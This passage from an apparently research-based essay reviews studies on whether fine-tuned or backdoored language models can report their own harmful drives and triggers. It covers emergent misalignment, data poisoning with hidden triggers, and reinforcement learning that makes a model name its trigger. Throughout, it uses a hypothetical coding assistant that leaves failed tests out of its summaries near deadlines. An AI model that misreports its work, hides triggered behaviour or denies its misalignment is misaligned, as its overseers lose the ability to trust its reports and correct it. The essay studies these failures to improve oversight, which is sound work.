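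That correlation depends heavily on the models with extreme scores. The three unaltered models score close to zero on both measures, and the three trained on wrong trivia score at or near the top of both. For the other nine, the rank correlation calculated from the paper's scores is only about 0.2. Leaving out extremes lowers almost any correlation, and nine models are too few for a firm estimate, but a developer who wants early warning will mostly be dealing with models in this middle range. Of the three models trained on insecure code, mini gave the most harmful answers (0.56) but rated itself the least harmful (0.24).

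The models trained on wrong and then correct trivia are the most worrying because their harmfulness was still 0.43, but they rated themselves at 0.14. Realignment reduced nano's harmfulness only from 0.73 to 0.60, while its self-rating dropped from 0.63 to 0.17. When the researchers offered a harmless and a harmful option in hypothetical situations, the realigned trivia models picked the harmful one about 9% of the time, so these choices gave no better warning than the self-ratings.

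The two columns in the table do not measure quite the same thing, because harmfulness comes from the worst of ten answers and self-assessment does not. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in twenty, the chance of at least one in ten tries is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Worst-of-ten scores can hide an improvement. If a model goes from giving harmful answers half the time to 15% of the time, it could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless, but about 80% of prompts would still get at least one harmful answer in ten tries, compared with nearly 100% before.

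The difference in scales may not be the whole explanation. The models trained on insecure code scored about as harmful as the realigned trivia models on the same worst-of-ten measure (0.39) but rated themselves far more harmful (0.36). Some of that 0.36 could be noise, since those models often gave irrelevant replies and the researchers scored ambiguous ones at 0.5 in two of the four formats. So it is unclear how badly the realigned trivia models misjudged their typical conduct. But a developer who relied on their self-assessment would have missed the harmful answers that remained.

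### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a clearer split between conduct and self-report. They trained copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it resembled more. One description might be of a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and the other of one that considers gender equality unnecessary.

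The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice never chose it. Yet all six gave many harmful answers. Over ten runs, the models that called themselves misaligned gave at least one harmful answer to 87 to 93% of prompts. The insecure code model did so for 65% of prompts, the security model for 97% and the legal model for 92%.

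The insecure-code model may have been right. If a share $F$ of prompts draws a harmful answer within ten independent runs, the average rate in a single run is at least

$$1 - (1 - F)^{1/10}.$$

For $F = 0.65$ this is about 10%, and a model that is harmful 10% of the time does resemble the cautious system more. That reasoning is much weaker for the security and legal models, whose minimum rates are about 30% and 22%, compared with 18 to 23% for the three models that called themselves misaligned. These rates are only lower bounds, but they are no evidence that the security and legal models behaved better.

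In another test, the researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial, sports and medical models chose their own very harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but chose their own harmless answers at about the rate expected by chance or less. The insecure-code model chose 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its very harmful ones, and the security and legal models also tended to choose their harmless answers more often.

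The test confirms, with actual answers rather than abstract labels, that the two groups of models describe themselves differently. It isn't a good test of whether a model recognises its own writing, because the alternative answer was always opposite in harmfulness. A model could get these results by picking whichever answer fitted its general idea of itself, so they don't show that any of the models knows what it tends to write.

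In a further experiment, each model predicted how harmful a judge would find its answer to a question, on a scale from 1 to 5, before giving the answer. All of the models predicted scores too close to the middle, overestimating the harm in their harmless answers and underestimating it in their harmful ones. Showing them the answer first helped only modestly. The models that accurately called themselves misaligned had the same bias as those that didn't, so they had no evident advantage in predicting particular answers. Weckauff and colleagues note that this pattern could be regression to the mean, in which uncertain guesses fall towards the average.

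Training can also change a model's self-report without changing the conduct it is supposed to describe. The researchers trained the model on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious before training it on the financial, sports and medical datasets. These models described themselves as more misaligned than models that skipped the first step, but their share of harmful answers hardly changed. If the self-assessments reflected the tendency to cause harm, they should have stayed about the same.

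The split between the two groups also appeared in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. Its financial, sports and medical versions chose the misaligned description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time, and the other three chose the aligned one 99%, 90% and 86% of the time.

### Different answers about insecure code

In the GPT-4.1 study, models trained on insecure code showed self-awareness, while in the Qwen study, a model called itself aligned. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions differed between the two studies.

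| Study | Question | Answer after training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Bozoukov and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | How secure is the code you write? | Insecure in 82 to 85% of answers |
| Vaugrante and colleagues, three sizes of GPT-4.1 | Are you aligned or misaligned? (graded) | 0.40 on average, up from 0.05 |
| Weckauff and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B | Are you aligned or misaligned? (graded) | Between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the unaltered model |
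| Weckauff and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B | Which of these two systems do you resemble? | The aligned one every time |

The range in the third row covers the insecure-code, security and legal models together. Both studies used the graded questions, and their results are very close. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.40 and the Qwen model scored no more than 0.41. One paper describes this as a model noticing its misalignment, and the other as a partial shift in a model that still identifies as aligned. The GPT-4.1 average combines models that scored differently, with the full model at 0.59 and nano at only 0.25.

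The Qwen study asked the model to choose between two systems in each of 150 pairs, ten times per pair, and kept only the majority answer. This can make a partial shift look like a flat denial. A model that picked the misaligned system in 20% of runs would pick it at least six times out of ten on fewer than 1% of pairs, so a result of zero would not be surprising. "Never" therefore means that the misaligned description never won a majority, and the model might still have chosen it occasionally.

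Models answered most accurately when asked about their code. The models in the first and last rows belong to the same family and learned from similar data, yet one usually reported that its code was insecure and the other never identified with a misaligned system. Differences in the models and their training could explain some of this contrast. But it fits the idea that fine-tuning gives a model information about a specific habit and much less about what that habit implies about its character. This is another reason to ask the coding assistant about its test summaries rather than its honesty.

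The measures of conduct are even harder to compare. One study averages the scores of the worst answers, and the other counts how many prompts draw an answer above a threshold, using different prompts and a different judge. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for reporting rates that depend on such choices in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A model might therefore answer correctly about the harm it usually does and still seem wrong to researchers who measured another kind. Domingues and colleagues also warn that common tests can count lost ability as misalignment. Self-assessment could have the same problem, where a model that answers at random scores about 0.5.

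### Whether the model is playing a villain

When a model that gives harmful answers also calls itself harmful, it may be playing a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that language models learn to imitate many characters during their early training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If $x$ is a coding task and $y$ is a solution with a hidden flaw, the odds that the Assistant is malicious ($M$) rather than ethical ($E$) change roughly as

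$$\frac{P(M \mid x, y)}{P(E \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, M)}{P(y \mid x, E)} \cdot \frac{P(M)}{P(E)}.$$

The formula shows why a small dataset could have a broad effect, although training doesn't literally calculate it. If a malicious programmer is twice as likely as an ethical one to write a certain kind of flaw, ten independent examples multiply the odds that the programmer is malicious by about 1,000. A malicious programmer is also more likely to give cruel advice, so the model becomes harmful on other topics.

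The formula also explains why training on the same code does less damage when the user asks for insecure code. An ethical programmer would write flawed code on request, such as for a security lesson, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned.

Evidence from inside models supports the idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares models before and after harmful fine-tuning and identifies several features in their activations that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controls emergent misalignment most strongly and, according to Marks and colleagues, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also describes a causal link between such features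 and the harmful behaviour.

A model that has taken on a villain's role can say it is misaligned without any insight into itself, because a villain would say so. Weckauff and colleagues offer this explanation for their financial, sports and medical models. It also fits some answers in the GPT-4.1 study, where models trained on wrong trivia said "World Domination" and "To create chaos" when asked what they would do without oversight. Answering trivia incorrectly gives a model no practice in domination, so these answers almost certainly come from stories about evil machines.

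Vaugrante and colleagues concede that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection, but point out that the self-assessments track independent measures of behavior and reverse after realignment. This evidence does not distinguish introspection from learned self-description, because training on correct answers would bring back the helpful character, and that character would describe itself as harmless. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* finds that a few hundred benign examples are enough to restore alignment. In the realigned trivia models, where self-assessment and behavior seem to have differed, the self-assessment matched the helpful role better than it matched the models' behavior.

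It might not matter to a developer that the model is playing a role when it reports on itself. If one persona feature causes both the harmful answers and the admission, the admission is grounded as defined here, because they share an internal cause. It would also meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, but not Lindsey's stricter one.

A role carries only what people generally know about such characters, so it can't supply details about a particular model. A villain's confession might tell an engineer that something went wrong in training, but she would still have to find out what the model does and when. The coding assistant's habits may not lead to a confession at all, because somebody who leaves out failed tests before a release sounds more like a tired employee than a villain, and tired employees don't usually call themselves misaligned.

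The persona explanation also doesn't explain all the evidence. No stock character wants people to say "ring", so the word game needs another explanation, such as a vector that makes the word prominent. A more serious difficulty is that the security and legal models called themselves aligned. If harmful training makes a model adopt a villain persona, these models should have reported misalignment too.

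The model may be imitating a villain who lies, since someone who secretly puts flaws in code would naturally claim that the code is fine. It would then have access to the truth about its conduct but not report it honestly. Two results count against this explanation. A person would also hide giving bad medical advice, yet the medical model admitted to being misaligned. A liar should also deny that his code is insecure, but the Qwen Coder model usually admitted it. The explanation can't be ruled out, though at present it looks like a way to make the theory fit any result.

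The self-description may also be out of date. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to predict their own acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. The training also changed that tendency, most of all in a Llama model, whose self-description afterwards partly matched its behavior before the training. The security and legal models might similarly have changed their conduct while keeping much of the original Qwen model's self-description.

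Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, suggest a related reason. Developers train assistants heavily to present themselves as helpful and harmless, and a general question about the model may bring out that answer. This intuition motivates their method, an adapter that trains a model to report on itself, but they don't establish it separately. It would explain why a specific question about code worked better than a general one about character. As with an outdated self-description, the model would be failing to access what it has recently learned to do, rather than hiding it.

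To look for an explanation inside their models, Weckauff and colleagues computed one direction that separates harmful from harmless answers and another that separates answers in which the model calls itself misaligned from those in which it calls itself aligned. The two directions were nearly orthogonal within each model. The researchers suggest that a model stores its conduct and its self-assessment separately, so one could change without the other.

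They call this analysis preliminary, and it does not explain the difference between the two groups. The directions were also nearly orthogonal in the financial, sports and medical models, whose self-descriptions matched their conduct. Two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, and these two came from different kinds of text, one from answers about sensitive topics and the other from answers about the model. The result still counts against the simplest form of introspection, in which a model would answer questions about its harmfulness using the same direction that distinguishes its harmful answers.

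### Inconsistent answers and unconsolidated drives

The experiments suggest that a model's drives may be coherent even when it contradicts itself about its character. The security model gave harmful answers on many subjects but still identified as aligned. The inconsistency was between its conduct and its self-report, so the report was unfaithful. The gambling model, by contrast, had a narrow habit and described it correctly every time.

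In the Qwen study, Weckauff and colleagues say that a model has a "coherent persona" when its harmful conduct and its self-description match. The term can mislead, because a model could have a coherent persona in this sense without having a coherent drive, or the reverse.

Contradictory answers can also come from error. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. This contradiction doesn't suggest that the model has competing drives about addition. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor who is trying to play one character but may be unconvincing because the stage directions are inconsistent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples similarly conflicts with a model's earlier training, so the model is likely to have some confusion about what it is like, whatever its drives are.

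Broad misconduct also does not prove that the model has an explicit goal. The trivia models' outputs expressed a desire for world domination, but none of these studies tested whether the models would take steps towards it or give up something else for it. A model with a general tendency to give bad answers could behave the same way and produce the same statements.

Repeated runs can show how far a model's misconduct depends on context. Suppose $p_i$ is the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to prompt $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all prompts. The variation in its conduct then splits into two parts:

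$$\bar p\,(1 - \bar p) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \overline{p_i(1 - p_i)}.$$

The first term on the right is large when the model reliably gives harmful answers to some prompts and harmless answers to others, as an unconsolidated drive would make it do. The second is large when answers to the same prompt vary randomly between harmful and harmless. Two models with the same overall rate of harmful answers can have completely different splits between the two terms. The Qwen study has ten answers to each prompt, so both terms could be calculated from its data. If the harmful answers clustered on a few kinds of prompt, researchers could ask the model about those situations and check whether it identifies them as the ones where it misbehaves.

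## Drives that act only in certain contexts

Suppose users mention a deadline in 5% of the coding assistant's conversations, and the assistant leaves out failed tests in 80% of those. If it never does so otherwise, the habit affects

$$0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.04,$$

or 4% of its summaries. When an engineer asks whether it reports failed tests, the assistant can honestly say yes, because that describes the other 96%. The answer fits its usual conduct and misses the drive completely.

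Rewording the question does not help much. An assistant with the habit should answer yes to "Do you ever leave out failed tests?", but so should a candid assistant without it, because nearly every assistant makes occasional mistakes. Asking about deadlines would distinguish the two, but the engineer would first have to suspect that deadlines matter. Reading summaries at random is also slow. In a sample of 50, she would expect to find two doctored ones, with a 13% chance of finding none.

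### Misalignment behind a trigger

A *trigger* is a feature of the input that switches on a trained behaviour. Attackers and researchers plant triggers deliberately, but a model can also acquire one by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes, all for fish or seafood, contained a poisonous ingredient. Afterwards the model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

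Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had the same result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25%.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has an unconditional effect and a conditional one, and that common remedies reduce the unconditional effect without fully erasing the conditional one. These effects correspond to the constant part $v$ and the context-dependent part $g(x)\,u$ of the earlier formula. If they are right, a remedy could take away the model's ability to report a drive while leaving part of the drive in place, because answers to neutral questions depend mostly on $v$. Vaugrante and colleagues studied models that did call themselves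 harmful, but those models had no contextual trigger.

Models can learn to mostly confine misaligned behavior to prompts with a trigger, even without harmless examples in their training data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models on harmful medical advice alone, with the same formatting instruction in every prompt as the trigger. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12 to 23% of the time with the instruction and 0 to 1% of the time without it. Containment was weaker for models trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 6 to 16% of the time without the instruction. Saxena suggests that ideas about risk and investment are part of so much general knowledge that the model can't easily isolate the harmful part.

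Once the trigger is present, these models are harmful on many subjects, whereas the coding assistant only leaves out failed tests. A drive can therefore depend on context and still be broad within it, so a trigger alone doesn't show that a drive is a small local habit.

### Recalling a cause from its effect

An engineer who doesn't know the context could ask the question in reverse, "When do you leave out failed tests?", but language models have a known weakness with reversed questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*".

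| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts that began with the name, the model, when given the description, gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the data, so it wasn't close to the answer either.

Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B given A. In a reasoner with consistent beliefs, that would also raise the probability of A given B, because

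$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

A language model computes the probability on each side of this equation directly from its weights, without deriving one from the other. An adjustment that improves one probability need not affect the other.

Training taught the coding assistant to respond to a deadline (A) with a summary that leaves out the failures (B). Fine-tuning often scores only the model's replies, as in Saxena's experiments. Since the trigger is in the user's message, the model then gets a lot of practice responding to it but never practices producing it. This matters because, according to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, a model can recall a fact in reverse only if training explicitly makes it predict the missing item.

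The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-3 learned sentences and the assistant learned a behavior. To answer "What do you do near a deadline?", the assistant has to describe its learned behavior, which the models in the previous section often managed. To answer "When do you leave out failed tests?", it also has to work backwards from the behavior to the situation that triggers it.

Berglund and colleagues found that the reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If the assistant wrote "Near a deadline I leave out failed tests" while reasoning, it could easily answer the engineer's question from that note, but it would have to think of deadlines before it could write the note.

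A more direct remedy is to train in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports much better recall of reversed facts after training a model on each text forwards and then in reverse, with units such as names kept intact. For a triggered habit, the reversed example would give the model a doctored summary and ask for a message that could have led to it.

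### Guessing the trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether reversed examples let a model name its own trigger. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to write vulnerable code in response to a different trigger. For each model, about a tenth of the 10,000 training examples contained the trigger.

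The prompt for the test explains what a backdoor is, describes what the hidden trigger makes the model do, and asks for the trigger, which isn't in the prompt. The researchers compare each guess $s_i$ with the real trigger $s$ by the words they share. They take the best of $k$ guesses and average over 100 prompts:

$$\text{awareness@}k = \operatorname{mean}\;\max_{i \le k} \frac{|s_i \cap s|}{|s_i \cup s|}.$$

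An exact guess of the trigger scores 1, and a two-word guess that includes a one-word trigger scores ½. After ordinary poisoning, both models scored 0 however many guesses they had. After training on reversed examples as well, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt. An earlier study by Jan Betley's group had more success with reversed examples on larger models, including GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suspect the results differ because small models reason too poorly and the earlier triggers were simpler.

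Scoring a model's description of its trigger by counting shared words is reasonable for a planted phrase but would work badly for a trigger that the model picked up by accident. When Saxena reworded a formatting trigger, misaligned answers fell from 22% to 10 or 11%, still far above the rate without the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that an instruction with the opposite meaning could also set off a planted persona. If the coding assistant said "when a release is close" and the expected answer was "deadline", its correct answer would score 0.

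Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. They started from the models trained on reversed examples and extended the test to five backdoors. At each step a model proposed several triggers. The researchers attached each proposal to ten requests, gave these to a frozen copy of the model, and had another model judge how often the backdoor behaviour appeared. With $E$ for that success rate and $L$ for a score that favours short triggers, the reward was

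$$R = \frac{E + E L}{2}.$$

A short guess that had no effect therefore received no reward. The system also stored the best guesses and reused them in later steps, because good guesses were rare at first.

In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero and then rose sharply over a short stretch of training. With the trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests, the reward reached about 0.8 in roughly the first 20 steps. Awareness scores, now measured with five guesses, rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1. The vulnerable-code model improved more gradually because it kept generating other phrases that also produced vulnerable code and earned some reward.

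The sudden jump may have come from the model learning which guesses worked, rather than becoming aware of its trigger, because it could test guesses on a frozen copy of itself. The sample answers look like the product of such a search. Early in training, the model proposed a phrase from the request, and the frozen copy still refused. Later it proposed the real trigger with an irrelevant string attached, which worked, and finally the trigger alone, which earned a slightly higher reward for being shorter. Even then, the model discussed the request in its reasoning before the answer but gave no grounds for choosing that word.

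Blind search can't fully explain these results, though, so something must have made the right guesses more likely. With 100 prompts, eight guesses per prompt and ten passes through the data, each model made about 8,000 guesses. If the trigger were one of 50,000 equally likely words, that many random guesses would find it about 15% of the time. They would almost never find a particular sequence of four words, yet the model's score still rose sharply for the one trigger, out of five, that was such a sequence.

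The poisoned model may have found the trigger without introspection. The reversed examples had trained it to write out prompts that contained the trigger, and reinforcement learning may have led it to recall those prompts. It may also have used general knowledge, because several of the triggers came from published papers on backdoors. To test these explanations, researchers could give an unpoisoned model the same prompts and the same feedback from the poisoned copy. If that model found the trigger just as quickly, the poisoned model's access to its own weights would not have helped.

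A developer may not care how the model found the trigger, as long as it is the right one. But the method needs a prompt that describes the bad behaviour and a judge that recognises it, so the developer must already know what the drive does. They couldn't have used it to discover that the coding assistant hides failed tests.

### Knowing that a habit exists, what it is and what sets it off

The assistant could tell the engineer that its behavior changes in some situations, that it sometimes leaves out failed tests, or that deadlines make it do so. Shen and colleagues tested only whether models know the trigger. A model could fail their test and still know that it has a conditional habit, or even what the habit is.

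Wang and colleagues tested whether a model can report that it has a trigger. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when a trigger was in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. The model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had a backdoor. The reversal curse doesn't explain this result, because the model didn't have to name the trigger. Betley's group had reported better results on the same task, so the failure may depend on the model or the training method.

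Wang and colleagues also found a possible reason why information about a habit might be present during a neutral question without being any use for a report. Their constant vector, which was enough to produce the whole conditional habit, acts at the last position in the prompt. At that position the model forms a query $q$ and compares it with a key $k_j$ for each earlier token, and the attention it pays to token $j$ is proportional to

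$$\exp\!\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The added vector seems to change $q$ so that the model attends more to the trigger if the trigger is there. When the researchers restored the original model's queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, but if it is right, the vector is less like a note that says "I take risks" and more like a smoke alarm, which contains no description of fire. A constant vector, then, doesn't guarantee that the model has anything to report.

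The best figures on how often models can report the habit itself come from Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests of models without their reporting adapter. They asked each model 100 general questions about behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the habit. Gemma 4 models succeeded on 17% of questions when the habit was switching to French, and on none when it was answering in the style of a computer terminal or phrasing replies as requests for cooperation. A model whose habit was giving false answers succeeded on 39%. Because one right answer in five was enough, these rates overstate how often a single answer was right. If the answers were independent, 17% would mean that only about 4% of single answers were right.

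The model with the highest rate of correct self-reports was also misaligned without its trigger, so its habit had leaked into ordinary conversations. A Qwen model with the same habit but less leakage never reported it, which fits the idea that self-report depends on the part of a drive that acts without the trigger. Leakage isn't always enough, however. Another Qwen model was trained to answer with the former German names of cities, and its activations showed signs of this training even on neutral text, but it gave no correct reports either.

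There is some evidence that models can describe a conditional habit unaided, mostly when the habit has leaked into other contexts. The evidence is mixed on whether a model can tell that it has such a habit, and there is almost no evidence that it can identify the trigger unaided. Even with an adapter that helps it describe its behaviour, a model that describes the habit correctly often invents the trigger.

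A description of the habit is probably the most useful of the three. If the assistant says only that it sometimes leaves out failed tests, the engineer can compare its summaries with the test logs. Among 10,000 conversations, she would find about 400 summaries that omit failed tests, all from conversations that mentioned a deadline, and she could work out the trigger herself. This comparison wouldn't reveal a trigger such as a secret phrase that no ordinary user types.

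### Asking while the trigger is present

So far the engineer has asked her questions in a fresh conversation, but the same model can give a different account of itself inside the triggering context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. All 90 included the same formatting instruction. The model behaves normally and identifies as ChatGPT without that instruction. When the researchers included it and asked for a name, models trained this way claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers.

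In another version, the researchers tried to contain the persona by adding a system prompt about role-play during training. With the formatting instruction but no system prompt, most of these models rarely or never gave Hitler's name. When the researchers restored the training prompt, nearly all answers gave it. The same model can therefore give opposite answers to the same question, each consistent with how it behaves in that context, and an interviewer who asks outside the training context gets the ordinary assistant's answers.

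The assistant can also identify the trigger more easily in a conversation that contains it. If the deadline is in the conversation, the assistant can point to it rather than recall it. This could matter for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. James Chua and colleagues found emergent misalignment in such models in 2025, as Dubiński and colleagues note. If a reasoning model wrote "the release is on Friday, so I'll keep the failures out," a reader would see both the habit and a possible trigger. This would not show that the model could name the trigger in a conversation without it.

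The engineer doesn't have to guess which context triggers the habit, because her users' conversations will include it. She could copy 1,000 real conversations, add a question at the end of each copy about whether the summary left anything out, and read the answers. About 50 of the conversations would mention a deadline, and about 40 of those would contain a doctored summary, so an honest description of the assistant's conduct in the deadline conversations would have to include the habit.

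An assistant questioned in the triggering context might answer by rereading the test log. It may also be less honest there than outside that context, because the triggered misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues describe includes deception. Such a model may therefore have better access to its drive when it is less likely to report it honestly.

The assistant could also blame the wrong feature of the conversation, just as the shoppers in the stocking study gave the wrong reason for their choice. The engineer can check this without relying on the assistant's honesty. If it blames the deadline, she can delete the deadline from the copy, run the assistant again several times, and see whether the summaries now mention the failed tests.

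## When self-reports become accurate during training

Most of the models described so far had finished training before researchers questioned them, so their answers can't show whether a model can report a habit as soon as the habit forms or only later. Suppose the coding assistant starts leaving out failed tests after 1,000 steps of training but can't describe the habit until step 3,000. An engineer who asks at step 2,000 will get a sincere but false denial.

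The most direct evidence on timing comes from two related papers about models' shopping preferences. These preferences are harmless, but researchers can measure how strongly each one affects a model's choices and compare that with what the model reports about it.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Each character shopped for one kind of thing: Macbeth for condos, for example, and Thor for refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character picked whichever option had the higher score

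$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and a model couldn't work out his tastes from what most buyers like. The researchers gave the models new pairs of options and used the models' choices to estimate how heavily they weighed each attribute. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences well.

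In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models a pair of options and asked them to report the five weights instead of choosing. The correlations between the reported weights and the weights the models actually used were 0.54 and 0.50. For roughly bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.54 means a model gets the sign of a weight right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without fine-tuning, the original models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains little of the accuracy.

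Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The paper gives about 0.80 as the highest correlation observed in people. But the new characters still faced choices with five attributes, and *Strangers to Themselves* found that gains from such training didn't carry over to a different kind of self-prediction.

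The researchers don't claim that their models introspect. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to state the right numbers without introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) says the study controls well for guessing from the prompt, but repeats the caution that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring a decision as it happens. Stored knowledge would be good enough for the engineer if it were up to date.

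### A gap between choosing and reporting

Plunkett's team questioned its models only at the end of fine-tuning. Atkinson and colleagues, who include Plunkett, repeated the experiment on open models and saved copies, called checkpoints, during training. They trained adapters on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (weights).

They compare three lists of five numbers for each character. The target weights $p$ generated the training data, the behavioural weights $\hat p$ are the ones that best explain the model's choices, and the reported weights $\tilde p$ are an average over 24 answers. Two correlations summarise them:

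$$\text{decision performance} = \operatorname{corr}(\hat p, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}(\hat p, \tilde p).$$

Suppose a model's choices of washing machines for Gregor Samsa imply the weights (100, −50, 0, 50, −100), and the model reports (80, −60, 20, 40, −80). Both lists sum to zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\frac{8000 + 3000 + 0 + 2000 + 8000}{\sqrt{25000}\,\sqrt{18400}} \approx 0.98.$$

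A report of (20, 60, −80, 40, −40) scores only 0.27. It has the wrong sign for the second attribute, and its largest number in magnitude is for the third, which has no effect on the choices.

The score ignores the overall size of the numbers, so a report of (10, −5, 0, 5, −10) would get a perfect 1. It measures whether the model correctly reports the direction and relative importance of each attribute, but not how strongly the attributes influence it overall. Because each report has only five numbers, a random one would often score above 0.27 for a single character, though random reports would be very unlikely to average that high over 100 characters.

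The averages for the 32B model were:

| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained this model on self-reports, so the rise differs from the sudden jump in trigger awareness that Shen and colleagues produced by rewarding correct guesses.

Erratic choices can't explain the low faithfulness score at checkpoint 1000. If the model had reported the target weights, its faithfulness would have equalled its decision performance, 0.82. Its choices therefore reflected much that it did not report.

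Before fine-tuning, every model except the smallest scored better than chance on faithfulness, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Fine-tuning then changed the choices, and the reports stopped matching them. All five models eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the 32B model showed signs of recovering its faithfulness. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative faithfulness scores, meaning that their reports tended to point the wrong way.

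The gap is more troubling because each question named the character and showed two products, as a real choice would. At checkpoint 1000, that context was enough for the model to choose well but not to report accurately. An engineer who asks the coding assistant about a specific release on Friday gives it much the same kind of context. Asking a model about the right situation therefore doesn't guarantee that it can access what drives its choices there.

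### Where the model stores a preference

A language model processes text through layers in a fixed order, and Qwen3 32B has 64 layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for the current word and earlier words, but it can't use what higher layers have computed until the model has written a word and read it back in. A preference that first takes effect in a high layer can still change a choice between A and B, but it comes too late for any part of the reporting process that runs in lower layers.

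To locate the 32B model's preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting from the bottom in one series and the top in another. After each removal, they checked how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target weights. Checkpoint 3000 responded to the removals five to six layers earlier than checkpoint 1000, which suggests the preferences had moved to earlier layers. The researchers speculate that reports become accurate once a preference is in an early enough layer for the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing information to use it, but they don't know why the preference moves.

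Comparing two checkpoints can't settle this, because the later one also had more training. The researchers therefore controlled the location directly in Qwen3 14B by training adapters on only some of its 40 layers and freezing the rest. When they trained all the layers, the model couldn't report its preferences accurately.

| Layers with an adapter | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Markedly higher than when later layers could change too |
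| Last 5, 10, 15 or 20 | About zero |
| Last 25, 30 or 35 | Negative |

Models with adapters on at least the first ten layers still made good choices, ending training with a decision performance of at least 0.75. The two lower rows show that a smaller adapter doesn't by itself make reports more faithful. This comparison is the best evidence that where a preference is stored affects how well the model can report it, since the model and the task stayed the same. The 14B model was evidently large enough to report its preferences, but ordinary training stored them where the model couldn't report them well.

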